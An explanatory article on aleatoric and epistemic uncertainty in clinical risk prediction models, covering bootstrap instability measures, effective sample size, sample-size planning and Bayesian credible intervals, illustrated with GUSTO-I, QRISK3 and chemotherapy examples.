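# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in medical risk classifiers, and how to read credible intervals over model samples

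## What a predicted risk means and two ways it can be uncertain

A medical risk classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and returns the probability of a health outcome. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as death within 30 days. The prediction can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for a dice player) is the uncertainty about the patient's outcome that remains even when the predicted risk is exactly correct. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is uncertainty about the risk itself, which may be wrong because developers learned it from a limited number of patients and made debatable choices when building the model.

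Suppose a model gives two heart attack patients the same 0.30 risk of dying within 30 days. One resembles thousands of patients in the development data, the records used to build the model. The other came to hospital in shock, with dangerously poor circulation, and resembles almost nobody in those records. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) describe a similar case in *Effective sample size*. Only 28 of the 1,214 heart attack patients in their sample had been in shock, so a prediction for someone in shock was in effect based on about 28 similar people.

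### From patient records to a number

Developers choose predictors, fit a model that maps predictor values to the outcome in patients whose outcomes they know, and test its predictions on other patients. British general practitioners, for example, use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, fitted it to 7.89 million patients from 981 practices and tested it on 2.67 million from 328 others. A doctor enters the patient's values and compares the result with a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the decision is to treat, test or refer. The threshold for statins in England is 10%.

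The model calculates risk only from the predictor values, so two people with the same values always receive the same risk. The number therefore describes a group. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that a doctor could explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by saying that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model predicts 30 will die within five years and 70 will be alive. Nobody can tell the patient whether they will be among the 30 or the 70.

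### The reference class problem

A model's developers decide which group a patient is compared with when they choose the predictors. If the predictors are age and sex, the group is patients of the same age and sex. Adding kidney function puts the patient in a smaller group, probably with a different death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn stated it in 1866 (Stern, 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*).

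Stern gives an example with six patients, three of whom will have the event. A method sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. Nine different methods could do this, and they all perform identically by the usual measures, but no patient is in the same group under all nine. Each patient who will have the event gets a risk of two thirds under six of the methods and one third under the other three.

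Real models behave much the same way. Stern reports that Lemeshow and colleagues applied two intensive-care mortality models to the same 11,320 patients. The models performed about equally well, and their predictions differed by 0.01 on average. But for 19.8% of patients, the two predicted risks differed by more than 20 percentage points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with three in common.

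Adding more detail about a patient may not isolate that patient's own risk. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers a man named Sam and his risk of dying in the next 12 months. Each added fact shrinks the group of people who match Sam, until only Sam is left, and a group of one has no useful death rate. Dawid sees little reason to think that the rate would settle at a stable value before then. Switching to another interpretation of probability may not help either. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) describes an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek that basically every interpretation meets some version of the problem.

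*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes the more relaxed view that there is no real problem, because one can simply pick a prediction method that is likely to be accurate on the groups one cares about. That is sound practical advice, but somebody still has to decide which groups matter. It also fits the observation in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that nobody can measure an individual probability, but one can measure the average outcome in a large group and use it to prove a model wrong. Once developers have fixed the predictors and the population, the expected share of people with given predictor values who have the outcome is a definite quantity, even if nobody knows it. A predicted risk is an estimate of that share.

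### An exact risk still leaves the outcome open

Write Y = 1 if the patient dies and Y = 0 if the patient lives, and let p be the risk. The average of Y is p. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, Y² always equals Y, so the average of Y² is p as well. The variance of the outcome follows:

Var(Y) = E[Y²] − (E[Y])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.30. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and is zero only when the outcome is certain. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* that the expectation of a yes/no outcome fixes its whole distribution, so there is no further spread to learn about. A doctor who knew that the risk was exactly 0.30 and predicted survival for each of 100 such patients would be wrong about 30 of them on average, and those deaths would not show that the risk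 was wrong.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about p itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50% or can offer 20% as a best guess from little data. The two heart attack patients likewise differ in how certain their predicted risk is. If a researcher watched n patients exactly like one of them, the share who died would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Thomassen and colleagues define the effective sample size as the n at which this variance equals the variance of the model's estimate. With an effective sample size of 2,000, the standard error around 0.30 is about 0.01. With 28, it is nearly 0.09, so a risk of 0.20 or 0.40 would not be surprising. The outcome variance is 0.21 for both patients because both have a predicted risk of 0.30.

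How much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic depends on the predictors. Suppose a blood test splits the patients at 0.30 into equal halves, one with a risk of 0.10 and the other with a risk of 0.50. The outcome variances in the two halves are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The variance was 0.21 before the split, so the test has removed some of the aleatoric uncertainty. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a model with more predictors is harder to fit and needs more data, which raises epistemic uncertainty. In the heart attack data, adding shock to an age-only model slightly raised the effective sample size for most patients without shock and drastically cut it for patients with shock.

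This dependence is one reason the terms remain in dispute. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds their usual use contradictory and proposes a replacement. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) would keep them if the user states which resource, such as more data or more features, could reduce the uncertainty. This is easy to do for a risk classifier if we hold the predictors fixed. The uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the risk given those predictors is aleatoric, and uncertainty about that risk is epistemic.

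### Three sources of epistemic uncertainty

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, divide epistemic uncertainty by where it comes from.

Estimation uncertainty comes from training on one finite sample of patients. Another 1,214 heart attack patients from the same population would have included different people in shock, perhaps 20 or 35, and a model trained on them would have learned a somewhat different effect of shock. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty.

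Model-choice uncertainty (Barreñada and colleagues say "model uncertainty") comes from picking one defensible approach over another. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) began with the predictors of QRISK2, the forerunner of QRISK3, then added others step by step, including calendar year and region, and finally changed how they filled in missing values. Among women whose risk was 9 to 10% under the first model, the middle 95% of risks under the last model ran from 4.4% to 16.3%. The first model put all of these women just below the 10% threshold for statins, but the last would have put some of them above it.

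Applicability uncertainty arises when a risk model's measurements or population differ between development and use. For example, hospitals may measure a biomarker with different assay kits or define an infection differently. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* (2019) reports that individual QRISK3 predictions changed substantially once the analysis accounted for differences between general practices.

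More data of the same kind may not reduce this last source of uncertainty. A million more records from hospitals that use one assay kit would not show how another hospital's kit reads, but a few blood samples tested on both kits might. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that some non-aleatoric uncertainty cannot be reduced by any amount of data from the setting of use, but can be removed by a single observation of a different kind. It is therefore unsafe to treat "epistemic" as meaning "goes away with more data", as people often do.

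The three sources also overlap. Calendar year contributed most to the spread that Pate and colleagues found, because the rate of cardiovascular disease in their data fell by about 4% a year. Leaving calendar year out of a model is a modelling choice, but that choice matters only because the population changed.

### Posterior, intervals and calibration

Developers who report uncertainty mostly report the estimation part, which Bayesian and frequentist statisticians express differently. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters before the data come in. It then weights each parameter setting by how probable that setting makes the observed data, which gives the posterior distribution. A more concentrated posterior means less estimation uncertainty. Each parameter setting implies a risk for a given patient, so the posterior also gives a distribution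 of risks for that patient. A 95% credible interval for the patient's risk is a range that contains 95% of the probability in that distribution, given the model, the prior and the data.

If researchers repeatedly drew new samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that the model's assumptions hold. The 95% is not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with traumatic brain injury, Riley and colleagues used the CRASH tool to obtain a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Confidence and credible intervals both give a range for the risk, not for the outcome, which will either occur or not.

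Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 30% of the patients it gives a risk of 0.30 have the outcome. The weakest version of calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall outcome rate. About 7% of the patients in GUSTO-I, a large heart attack dataset, died within 30 days, so a model that gave every patient a risk of 7% would pass without distinguishing between them. The strongest version requires predicted risks to match outcome frequencies for every combination of predictor values. Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, calls that level "usually utopic", since most combinations are too rare to check.

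### Good performance overall, unstable risks for individuals

Validation studies typically report calibration together with discrimination, a model's ability to separate patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic. Among all pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, it is the share in which the patient who had the outcome has the higher predicted risk. The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk would not change it.

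Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) show in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* that a patient's predicted risk can vary widely even when the model's c-statistic is stable. They built a model on 500 GUSTO-I patients, 35 of whom had died, and then rebuilt it many times on resampled versions of the same data. The c-statistic changed little, with 95% of its values between 0.77 and 0.82. But a patient with a risk of 0.2 under the original model received anything from about 0 to 0.8 under the rebuilt ones. With all 40,830 patients, that range narrowed to 0.15 to 0.25. The original small-sample model had a slightly better c-statistic than the full-sample model, 0.82 against 0.80, so choosing by c-statistic would have meant picking the model based on far less data.

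Calibration can miss the problem too, because it averages over groups. Take 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 0.30, of whom 300 die. Ten of them came in shock and had a true risk of 0.60, and six of those ten die. Among the other 990, the death rate is 29.7%. The prediction matches the death rate for the whole group, so a calibration check doesn't show the error for the ten patients. If a model built on another sample gave those ten a risk of 0.10 and everyone else the same risk as before, the average prediction would fall by only 0.002.

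Ordinary validation does not measure this kind of instability. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, explain that it treats the published model as fixed, so the confidence intervals around the model's performance reflect only the limited number of patients in the validation sample. When they also allowed for uncertainty in the model, it accounted for 12% of the total variance for the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome) and 78% for the calibration slope (which indicates whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate). These shares describe a whole validation sample. Measuring the stability of one patient's risk requires comparing that patient's predictions across many model samples, which are plausible alternative versions of the model. Developers can produce them with the bootstrap by repeating the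 model building on resampled patients.

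## Estimating uncertainty by refitting the model on resampled patients

The most direct way to measure estimation uncertainty would be to recruit many new samples of patients, each as large as the original, build a model on each, and see how much a given patient's predicted risk varies. This is easy in a simulation because the researcher sets the true risks. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated 1,000 samples of 100 patients and built a model on each. For one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the predicted risks ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 patients per sample, the predicted risks for a person with a true risk of 0.5 still varied by about 0.1 either way.

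In practice, developers have one sample of patients and do not know anyone's true risk. They can use the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, to treat that sample as if it were the population and draw new samples from it. If the original sample represents the population well, models fitted to the redrawn samples should differ from one another about as much as models fitted to new samples from the population would.

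### The procedure

Riley and Collins recommend these steps for a model that developers have already built on N patients:

1. Use the original model to predict a risk for each of the N patients.
2. Draw N patients at random from the same data, with replacement.
3. Build a new model on this bootstrap sample, repeating every step that led to the original model.
4. Use the new model to predict a risk for each of the N original patients.
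5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B bootstrap models.
6. Store each patient's original prediction and B bootstrap predictions in one dataset.
7. Summarise how widely each patient's predictions vary.

"With replacement" means each patient goes back into the pool after a draw. The chance of missing a given patient in all N draws is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for any large N, so a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the patients and repeats others. If 21 of 300 heart attack patients died, the number of deaths in a bootstrap sample will usually fall between 12 and 30, and a model built on 12 deaths can differ considerably from one built on 30. The bootstrap sample has to be as large as the original dataset, because models built on fewer patients would vary more than the original model does.

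Riley and Collins suggest at least 200 repetitions. That is enough for a rough average but a small number for a 95% interval, because each end of the interval then depends on about five extreme predictions. Published examples have used 500, 1,000 or 10,000.

### Instability plots and the mean absolute difference

A prediction instability plot has the original predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the bootstrap predictions on the vertical axis. If all the models agreed, every point would lie on the diagonal. The vertical spread of a patient's points shows how unstable that patient's prediction is. Developers usually add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which mark a 95% stability interval. Riley and Collins avoid calling it a "confidence interval" because that implies that a true risk probably lies inside.

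To put a number on the scatter, they take the average distance between a patient's bootstrap predictions and the original one, and call it the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE):

MAPE = (|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

Here p is the original prediction and p₁ to p_B are the bootstrap predictions. Suppose the original model gives a patient a risk of 0.30, and five bootstrap models give 0.22, 0.35, 0.27, 0.41 and 0.30. The distances from 0.30 are 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.11 and 0, which add up to 0.27, so the MAPE is 0.054. If we kept the signs, the differences would mostly cancel and average only 0.01. The word "error" is a little misleading, because nobody knows the patient's true risk and the MAPE treats the bootstrap predictions as if they were the truth.

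Riley and Collins calculated the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) for a model with seven predictors and 300 patients from GUSTO-I. The average MAPE was 0.03, but it reached 0.17 for some patients. For a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.5, the bootstrap models' predictions ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. With all 40,830 patients, the average MAPE was 0.0027 and the maximum was 0.02.

An average MAPE also needs to be compared with the size of the predicted risks. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (Butler, Spirtos and colleagues, 2026) reports an average MAPE of 0.008 for a model built on 6,021 English children, and describes this as very low. The median predicted risk was only 0.04, though, so 0.008 is a fifth of a typical prediction. For a child with a predicted risk of 0.20, the stability interval ran from 0.10 to 0.30, entirely above the high-risk threshold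 of 0.08, so the high-risk label was stable. But only 94 of the 750 children above the threshold had poor mental health at seven. Most of the uncertainty about any one child's outcome was aleatoric, which refitting the model does not measure.

When a decision depends on a risk threshold, developers can also measure how often the refitted models would change it. The classification instability index is the share of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley and colleagues computed this index for a threshold of 0.1. When they built the model on 500 patients, 15 to 20% of the bootstrap models put some people with an original estimated risk of 0.2 below the threshold. When they used the full dataset, the index was small except for people whose estimated risk was very close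 to 0.1.

### Why the bootstrap has to repeat every step

Developers often use the data to choose which predictors to keep. They also tune the model by trying different settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, and keeping those that predict best. A different sample might have led them to different choices. If they reuse the original choices in every bootstrap sample, the refitted models will be too similar and the intervals will be too narrow. Riley and Collins cite a 1989 demonstration in which Altman and Andersen bootstrapped a model, including the selection of its predictors. The intervals for individual risks were markedly wider than those calculated from the final model alone.

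The lasso is a penalty that shrinks the weights of predictors towards zero and drops some predictors altogether, so that the model is less likely to fit chance patterns. The predictors it keeps can vary between bootstrap samples. Riley and Collins applied it to 752 heart attack patients, 53 of whom had died, and added 20 columns of random numbers to the seven real predictors. The lasso kept different random columns in different samples and sometimes dropped important real predictors. A patient with an original predicted risk of 0.3 received risks from about 0.1 to 0.6 across the refitted models. Forcing all 27 predictors into the model widened that range to 0.05 to 0.7.

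Tuning also affects how stable the predictions are. Riley and Collins used the same 752 patients and the seven real predictors to build random forests, which average many decision trees, each grown on its own resampled set of patients. With the software's default settings, which don't limit tree depth, the average MAPE was 0.047. Limiting the trees to a depth of three reduced it to 0.019, about the same as for a lasso model. When they used the data to tune the settings, the predictions were less stable than with either fixed choice. A bootstrap that kept the tuned settings fixed would not have measured that added instability.

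Setting patients aside for a later step can have a similar effect. Riley and Collins built the more stable forest on 452 of the 752 patients and used the other 300 to correct its calibration. The average MAPE rose from 0.019 to 0.045, mainly because the forest was built on fewer patients. Developers can detect this with the bootstrap only if they redo the split for each bootstrap sample.

Some modelling steps are hard to automate. A statistician who looks at a graph and decides to model the effect of blood pressure as a curve cannot realistically repeat that judgement 1,000 times. Riley and Collins accept that some compromise may be necessary, but the resulting intervals will probably be too narrow.

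### Heart attack models built on 40,830 and 500 patients

In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley and colleagues used the bootstrap to show how sample size affects risk estimates for individual patients. They used logistic regression with eight predictors and a lasso penalty. Logistic regression adds up weighted predictor values and converts the total into a probability. They fitted one version of the model to all 40,830 GUSTO-I patients and another to a random 500. They then built 10,000 bootstrap models for each version and applied them to the same five people.

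The small-sample model estimated one patient's risk of dying within 30 days at 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. The average risk in the dataset was 0.07, so this patient's risk might be close to average or above one half. Riley and colleagues concluded that the small-sample model could not inform decisions for some patients. The large-sample model gave much narrower intervals.

Spread shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many patients. In the earlier "multiverse" paper, which used the same two sample sizes, the average MAPE was 0.023 with 500 patients and 0.0028 with 40,830. With 82 times as many patients, MAPE fell about eightfold, close to the ninefold drop expected from the square root of 82.

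### Turning the spread into a number of similar patients

Doctors and patients may find it hard to judge a variance or a MAPE. The effective sample size, N*, expresses the same information as a number of similar patients. It is the group size at which the variance of the group's outcome rate, p(1 − p)/N*, equals the variance of the predicted risk across model samples, so:

N* = p(1 − p) / Var(predicted risk)

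The numerator is the aleatoric variance of the outcome, and the denominator is the variance from estimation uncertainty. Thomassen and colleagues first proposed the measure for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, for which a formula gives the denominator. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extended it to machine learning. The ratio works for any model that outputs the risk of a yes/no outcome, and the denominator can be estimated with the bootstrap.

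The patient at 0.30 had bootstrap predictions of 0.22, 0.35, 0.27, 0.41 and 0.30. The variance of these five numbers is 0.00535, and p(1 − p) is 0.21, so N* is 0.21/0.00535, or about 39. We can make a rough estimate for the heart attack patient at 0.24 by assuming the predictions follow a bell curve, so that a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations. This patient's interval is 0.50 wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 and an N* of about 11. Although the developers had data on 500 patients, their model was about as informative for this person as observing 11 similar patients.

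### Five models with similar accuracy and very different effective sample sizes

Thomassen and colleagues compared five types of model on the 23,034 GUSTO-I patients treated in the United States, all with the same 15 candidate predictors. They used logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, an elastic net (here, logistic regression with a penalty similar to the lasso) and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They estimated effective sample sizes from 200 bootstrap models of each type and tested accuracy on the 17,796 patients treated in other countries.

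| Model | c-statistic | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

The models were also similarly calibrated, with calibration slopes (ideally 1) ranging from 0.96 for XGBoost to 1.04 for the random forest. A developer who looked only at the usual measures would have had little reason to prefer one model to another. Yet for a patient at the average risk of 7%, an effective sample size of 2,532 gives a standard error of 0.005, while one of 4 gives 0.13, nearly twice the risk.

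The random forest result probably should not count against random forests in general. Thomassen and colleagues ran the forest with default settings to save computing time, and Riley and Collins had found that limiting tree depth made a forest far more stable.

Part of the neural network's instability may come from training, which usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on identical data can give the same patient different predictions. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) separates this effect from that of resampling by comparing models trained on resampled data with models trained on the same data from different random starts. In both sets of models, on simulated and GUSTO-I patients, predictions varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression.

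Logistic regression gave some patients an effective sample size above 23,034, the number of patients in the data, but only at very low predicted risks. Logistic regression works with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small error in the log-odds changes the risk by about p(1 − p) times that error. If V is the variance of the log-odds, the variance of the risk is about [p(1 − p)]²V, and the effective sample size N* is about 1/[p(1 − p)V]. For a patient with a risk of 0.005 and a standard error of 0.07 in the log-odds, N* is about 41,000. The model achieves this precision by assuming a particular relationship between predictors and risk, which lets it use information from very different patients, so the effective sample size is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

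A high effective sample size does not mean a model is good. A model that predicted the overall death rate for every patient would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for each one. Comparing the five models is informative because their accuracy was so similar.

The lowest effective sample sizes matter as well as the medians. The elastic net had a lower median than logistic regression, but its lowest value for any patient was 59, compared with 12 for logistic regression. A developer who worries most about unusual patients might reasonably prefer the elastic net.

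### Resampling patients or simulating their outcomes

The ordinary bootstrap redraws patients together with their outcomes. Developers can instead use a parametric bootstrap, which keeps each patient's predictor values and simulates a new outcome from the fitted model. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 then dies in about 30% of the simulated datasets. The developers refit the model to each dataset and compare the predictions as before.

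Thomassen and colleagues tested which version is more accurate using simulated data, so that they would know each patient's true effective sample size. They fitted each type of model to 2,812 GUSTO-I patients, chosen to include 900 deaths, and treated the fitted model as the truth. They then generated 100 new sets of outcomes from it and refitted the model to each. The spread of those 100 refitted models gave each patient's true effective sample size. Finally, they ran 200 bootstrap repetitions of each kind on every simulated dataset and compared the estimates with the true values.

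The ordinary bootstrap was close to the truth for logistic regression and the elastic net. Its values were somewhat too high for XGBoost, much too high for the random forest and too low for the neural network. The random forest error is more dangerous than the neural network error because values that are too high make predictions look more certain than they are. The ordinary bootstrap is guaranteed to work only under conditions that many machine-learning models violate, and tree-based models are especially likely to violate them. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate overall, so Thomassen and colleagues used it to compare the five models.

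There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, Thomassen and colleagues tuned each model once and kept those settings throughout the simulations, because retuning every time would have taken too much computing. The simulations therefore do not show how well either bootstrap captures the uncertainty that tuning adds. Second, the set-up favoured the parametric bootstrap because the true outcomes were generated the same way it generates its data, from a model of the same type as the one under test, with the predictor values held fixed. With real patients, the fitted model is never quite right. If it misses an interaction between age and shock, for example, the outcomes that the parametric bootstrap simulates will lack that interaction too. Thomassen and colleagues call for tests in other settings.

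Both kinds of bootstrap mainly measure estimation uncertainty. They cannot show how a model would behave in a population that the data do not represent. Riley and colleagues warn in the "multiverse" paper that small, unrepresentative samples may lead developers to underestimate instability even in the intended population. Developers could include some model-choice uncertainty by choosing at random among several defensible methods in step 3. Riley and colleagues consider this usually unnecessary, but the five models that Thomassen and colleagues compared often gave the same patient quite different risks, so the extra spread can be substantial.

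### What developers need to save

A doctor with a new patient cannot run the bootstrap, because it requires the development data. Thomassen and colleagues propose that developers run it once and save a minimal version of each bootstrap model, containing only what is needed to calculate a risk from the predictors. Software can then apply all the saved models to the new patient and calculate the variance of their predictions. For a logistic regression with 20 coefficients, 200 saved models contain only 4,000 numbers. Large neural networks would need far more storage.

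Riley and colleagues note in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that developers of a standard regression model can instead publish the variance-covariance matrix of its coefficients, which records how uncertain each coefficient is and how the errors in different coefficients are related. Developers could also release the original data with code.

Most published models don't come with any of this. Researchers who test such a model on new patients can still put an interval around its calibration curve, but the interval is the same for everyone with the same predicted risk, however common or rare their other characteristics are. In a breast cancer example from the same paper, patients with a predicted risk of recurrence of 0.8 had an interval of 0.78 to 1.00 for their actual risk.

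### Planning a study for precise individual risks

Developers should ideally recruit enough patients in the first place. If a model still turns out to be unstable, they can look for more data or choose a simpler method. They can also train a neural network to be stable under resampling, as *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes.

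The usual formulas for minimum sample size are meant to ensure a precise estimate of average risk and limit overfitting (fitting chance patterns). They do not guarantee stable predictions for individuals. In Riley and Collins's simulation, calibration was fairly stable at the minimum of 385 patients, but the risk predicted for an individual still varied a great deal from one model to another.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, offer a way to plan for individual precision before fitting a model. The developer lists the core predictors, describes how they are distributed in the population, and specifies a plausible model, perhaps one from an earlier study. For logistic regression, the variance of a patient's log-odds is then:

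Var(log-odds) = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Here x is the patient's predictor values (with a 1 for the intercept), n is the number of patients in the study, and I is Fisher's unit information matrix, which describes how much one patient's record contributes on average to estimating the coefficients. After calculating I once, the developer can work out every patient's interval for any sample size. Patients with unusual predictor values generally have a larger x I⁻¹ xᵀ, so estimating their risks with the same precision takes a larger study. The free program pmstabilityss does the calculation.

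Riley and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes/no predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. The usual sample-size formulas gave a minimum of 453 participants. At that size the average interval was 0.08 wide, but patients with a risk of 0.49 had an interval from 0.28 to 0.70. The model gives that risk to people with all three predictors, who make up about 2% of the population, so a study of 453 would include about ten of them. Getting every interval down to a width of 0.1 would take 9,126 participants, about 20 times as many.

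Such a large study may be unnecessary. The suggested risk threshold for preventive treatment was 0.06, and an interval from 0.28 to 0.70 lies far above it. Even for patients with an estimated risk of 0.13, only about 5% of the uncertainty distribution fell below the threshold with 453 participants, so Riley and colleagues judged that number adequate. If the threshold were 0.20, they would recommend about 1,224 participants, to narrow the interval for the patients at 0.13. The required sample size therefore depends on the decision the model is meant to support. Patients very close to a threshold will remain hard to classify in any study of realistic size.

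The method can also show unequal precision between groups before anyone builds the model. For a planned model of acute kidney injury with 795 intensive-care patients, the average interval was 0.13 wide for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) extended the method to time-to-event outcomes in part 2 of the same work, and Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) to continuous outcomes in part 3.

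These formulas apply to regression. For other methods, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, recommend simulating the whole study. The developer specifies a reference model as the truth and uses it to generate a large target population, typically of at least 100,000 people. The developer then generates a development dataset of the planned size, builds a model on it with the intended method, including any tuning, and applies that model to the target population. Repeating these three steps at least 1,000 times lets the developer see how far each person's predictions spread around their known true risk.

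The developer can also estimate the probability that a single study will succeed, called assurance in this framework. The target might be a 90% chance that the average MAPE will be below 0.05. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) presents pmsims, an R package for this kind of simulation-based planning. The result depends on the reference model, which is partly a guess until the data are available. Riley and colleagues therefore suggest trying several plausible reference models, or drawing one at random in each repetition so that the recommended sample size reflects the uncertainty about it.

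## Estimating uncertainty with Bayesian models and neural-network ensembles

The bootstrap produces model samples by resampling the data. In a Bayesian analysis, developers keep the data fixed and draw model samples from the posterior, so more plausible parameter settings appear more often.

### From a prior to a distribution of risks

In logistic regression, a patient's log-odds is a weighted sum of the predictor values:

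log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The likelihood of a setting of the coefficients (b₀, b₁ and so on) is the probability it gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. To calculate it, multiply together p for every patient who had the outcome and 1 − p for every patient who did not. It combines with the prior to give the posterior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all settings makes the probabilities add up to 1.

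In a made-up example, heart attack patients without shock have a known log-odds of death of −2.6, or a risk of 0.07. The only unknown is the coefficient for shock, which can be 1, 2 or 3, giving a patient in shock a risk of 0.17, 0.35 or 0.60. Five of ten patients in shock died. If the three values were equally probable beforehand, their posterior probabilities are 4%, 42% and 54%, and the average risk is 0.48. Developers who doubted that shock has a large effect might have chosen prior probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The same ten patients would then give posterior probabilities of 15%, 52% and 33%, and an average risk of 0.41. With hundreds of patients in shock, the likelihood would outweigh either prior.

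In a real model the coefficients can take any value, so developers draw several thousand sets of coefficients from the posterior and calculate the patient's risk under each. The average of these risks is the predicted risk, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% credible interval. As with the bootstrap, the risks usually vary most for patients who resemble few others in the data.

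### Two ways to approximate the posterior

Adding up three settings is easy. With hundreds of coefficients there is no formula for the total, and developers have to approximate the posterior.

Metropolis–Hastings sampling starts at one setting of the coefficients and proposes a small random change. If prior × likelihood is higher at the new setting, the sampler moves there. If it is half as high, the sampler moves with probability one half and otherwise stays where it is. The sampler records its current setting after each step and repeats the process many thousands of times. In the long run, the share of recorded settings in each region matches that region's posterior probability. The sampler doesn't have to compute the total of prior × likelihood over all settings, because that total cancels out when two settings are compared. A run that is too short covers only part of the posterior.

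Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a separate bell curve for each coefficient. An optimiser adjusts the centre and width of every curve until they match the posterior as closely as independent bell curves can. This is much faster, but running it longer does not remove the error caused by the simpler shape.

### Chemotherapy patients, two priors and two approximations

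Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, tested how much these choices matter. They predicted emergency visits and hospital admissions within 30 days of starting chemotherapy, using 760 variables from the health records of 8,439 patients. Of these patients, 1,306 had the outcome. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the patients and tested the models on the rest.

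One of their priors was the Laplace prior, which peaks at zero and is the Bayesian counterpart of the lasso penalty. The other was a horseshoe prior, whose sharper peak and thicker tails shrink most coefficients almost to zero but leave a few large ones nearly untouched. They used the Laplace prior with both approximations and the horseshoe prior only with Metropolis–Hastings, and compared all three models with an ordinary lasso. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed outcome rate across groups of patients with similar predictions.

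| Model | c-statistic (95% interval) | Expected calibration error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.806 (0.775–0.834) | 0.045 (0.030–0.075) |
| Laplace prior, variational inference | 0.776 (0.745–0.807) | 0.242 (0.227–0.267) |
| Laplace prior, Metropolis–Hastings | 0.769 (0.738–0.800) | 0.032 (0.019–0.064) |
| Horseshoe prior, Metropolis–Hastings | 0.807 (0.780–0.834) | 0.006 (below 0.001–0.055) |

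With the Laplace prior, switching from variational inference to sampling cut the calibration error from 0.242 to 0.032 and hardly changed the c-statistic. With sampling, switching from the Laplace to the horseshoe prior raised the c-statistic from 0.769 to 0.807.

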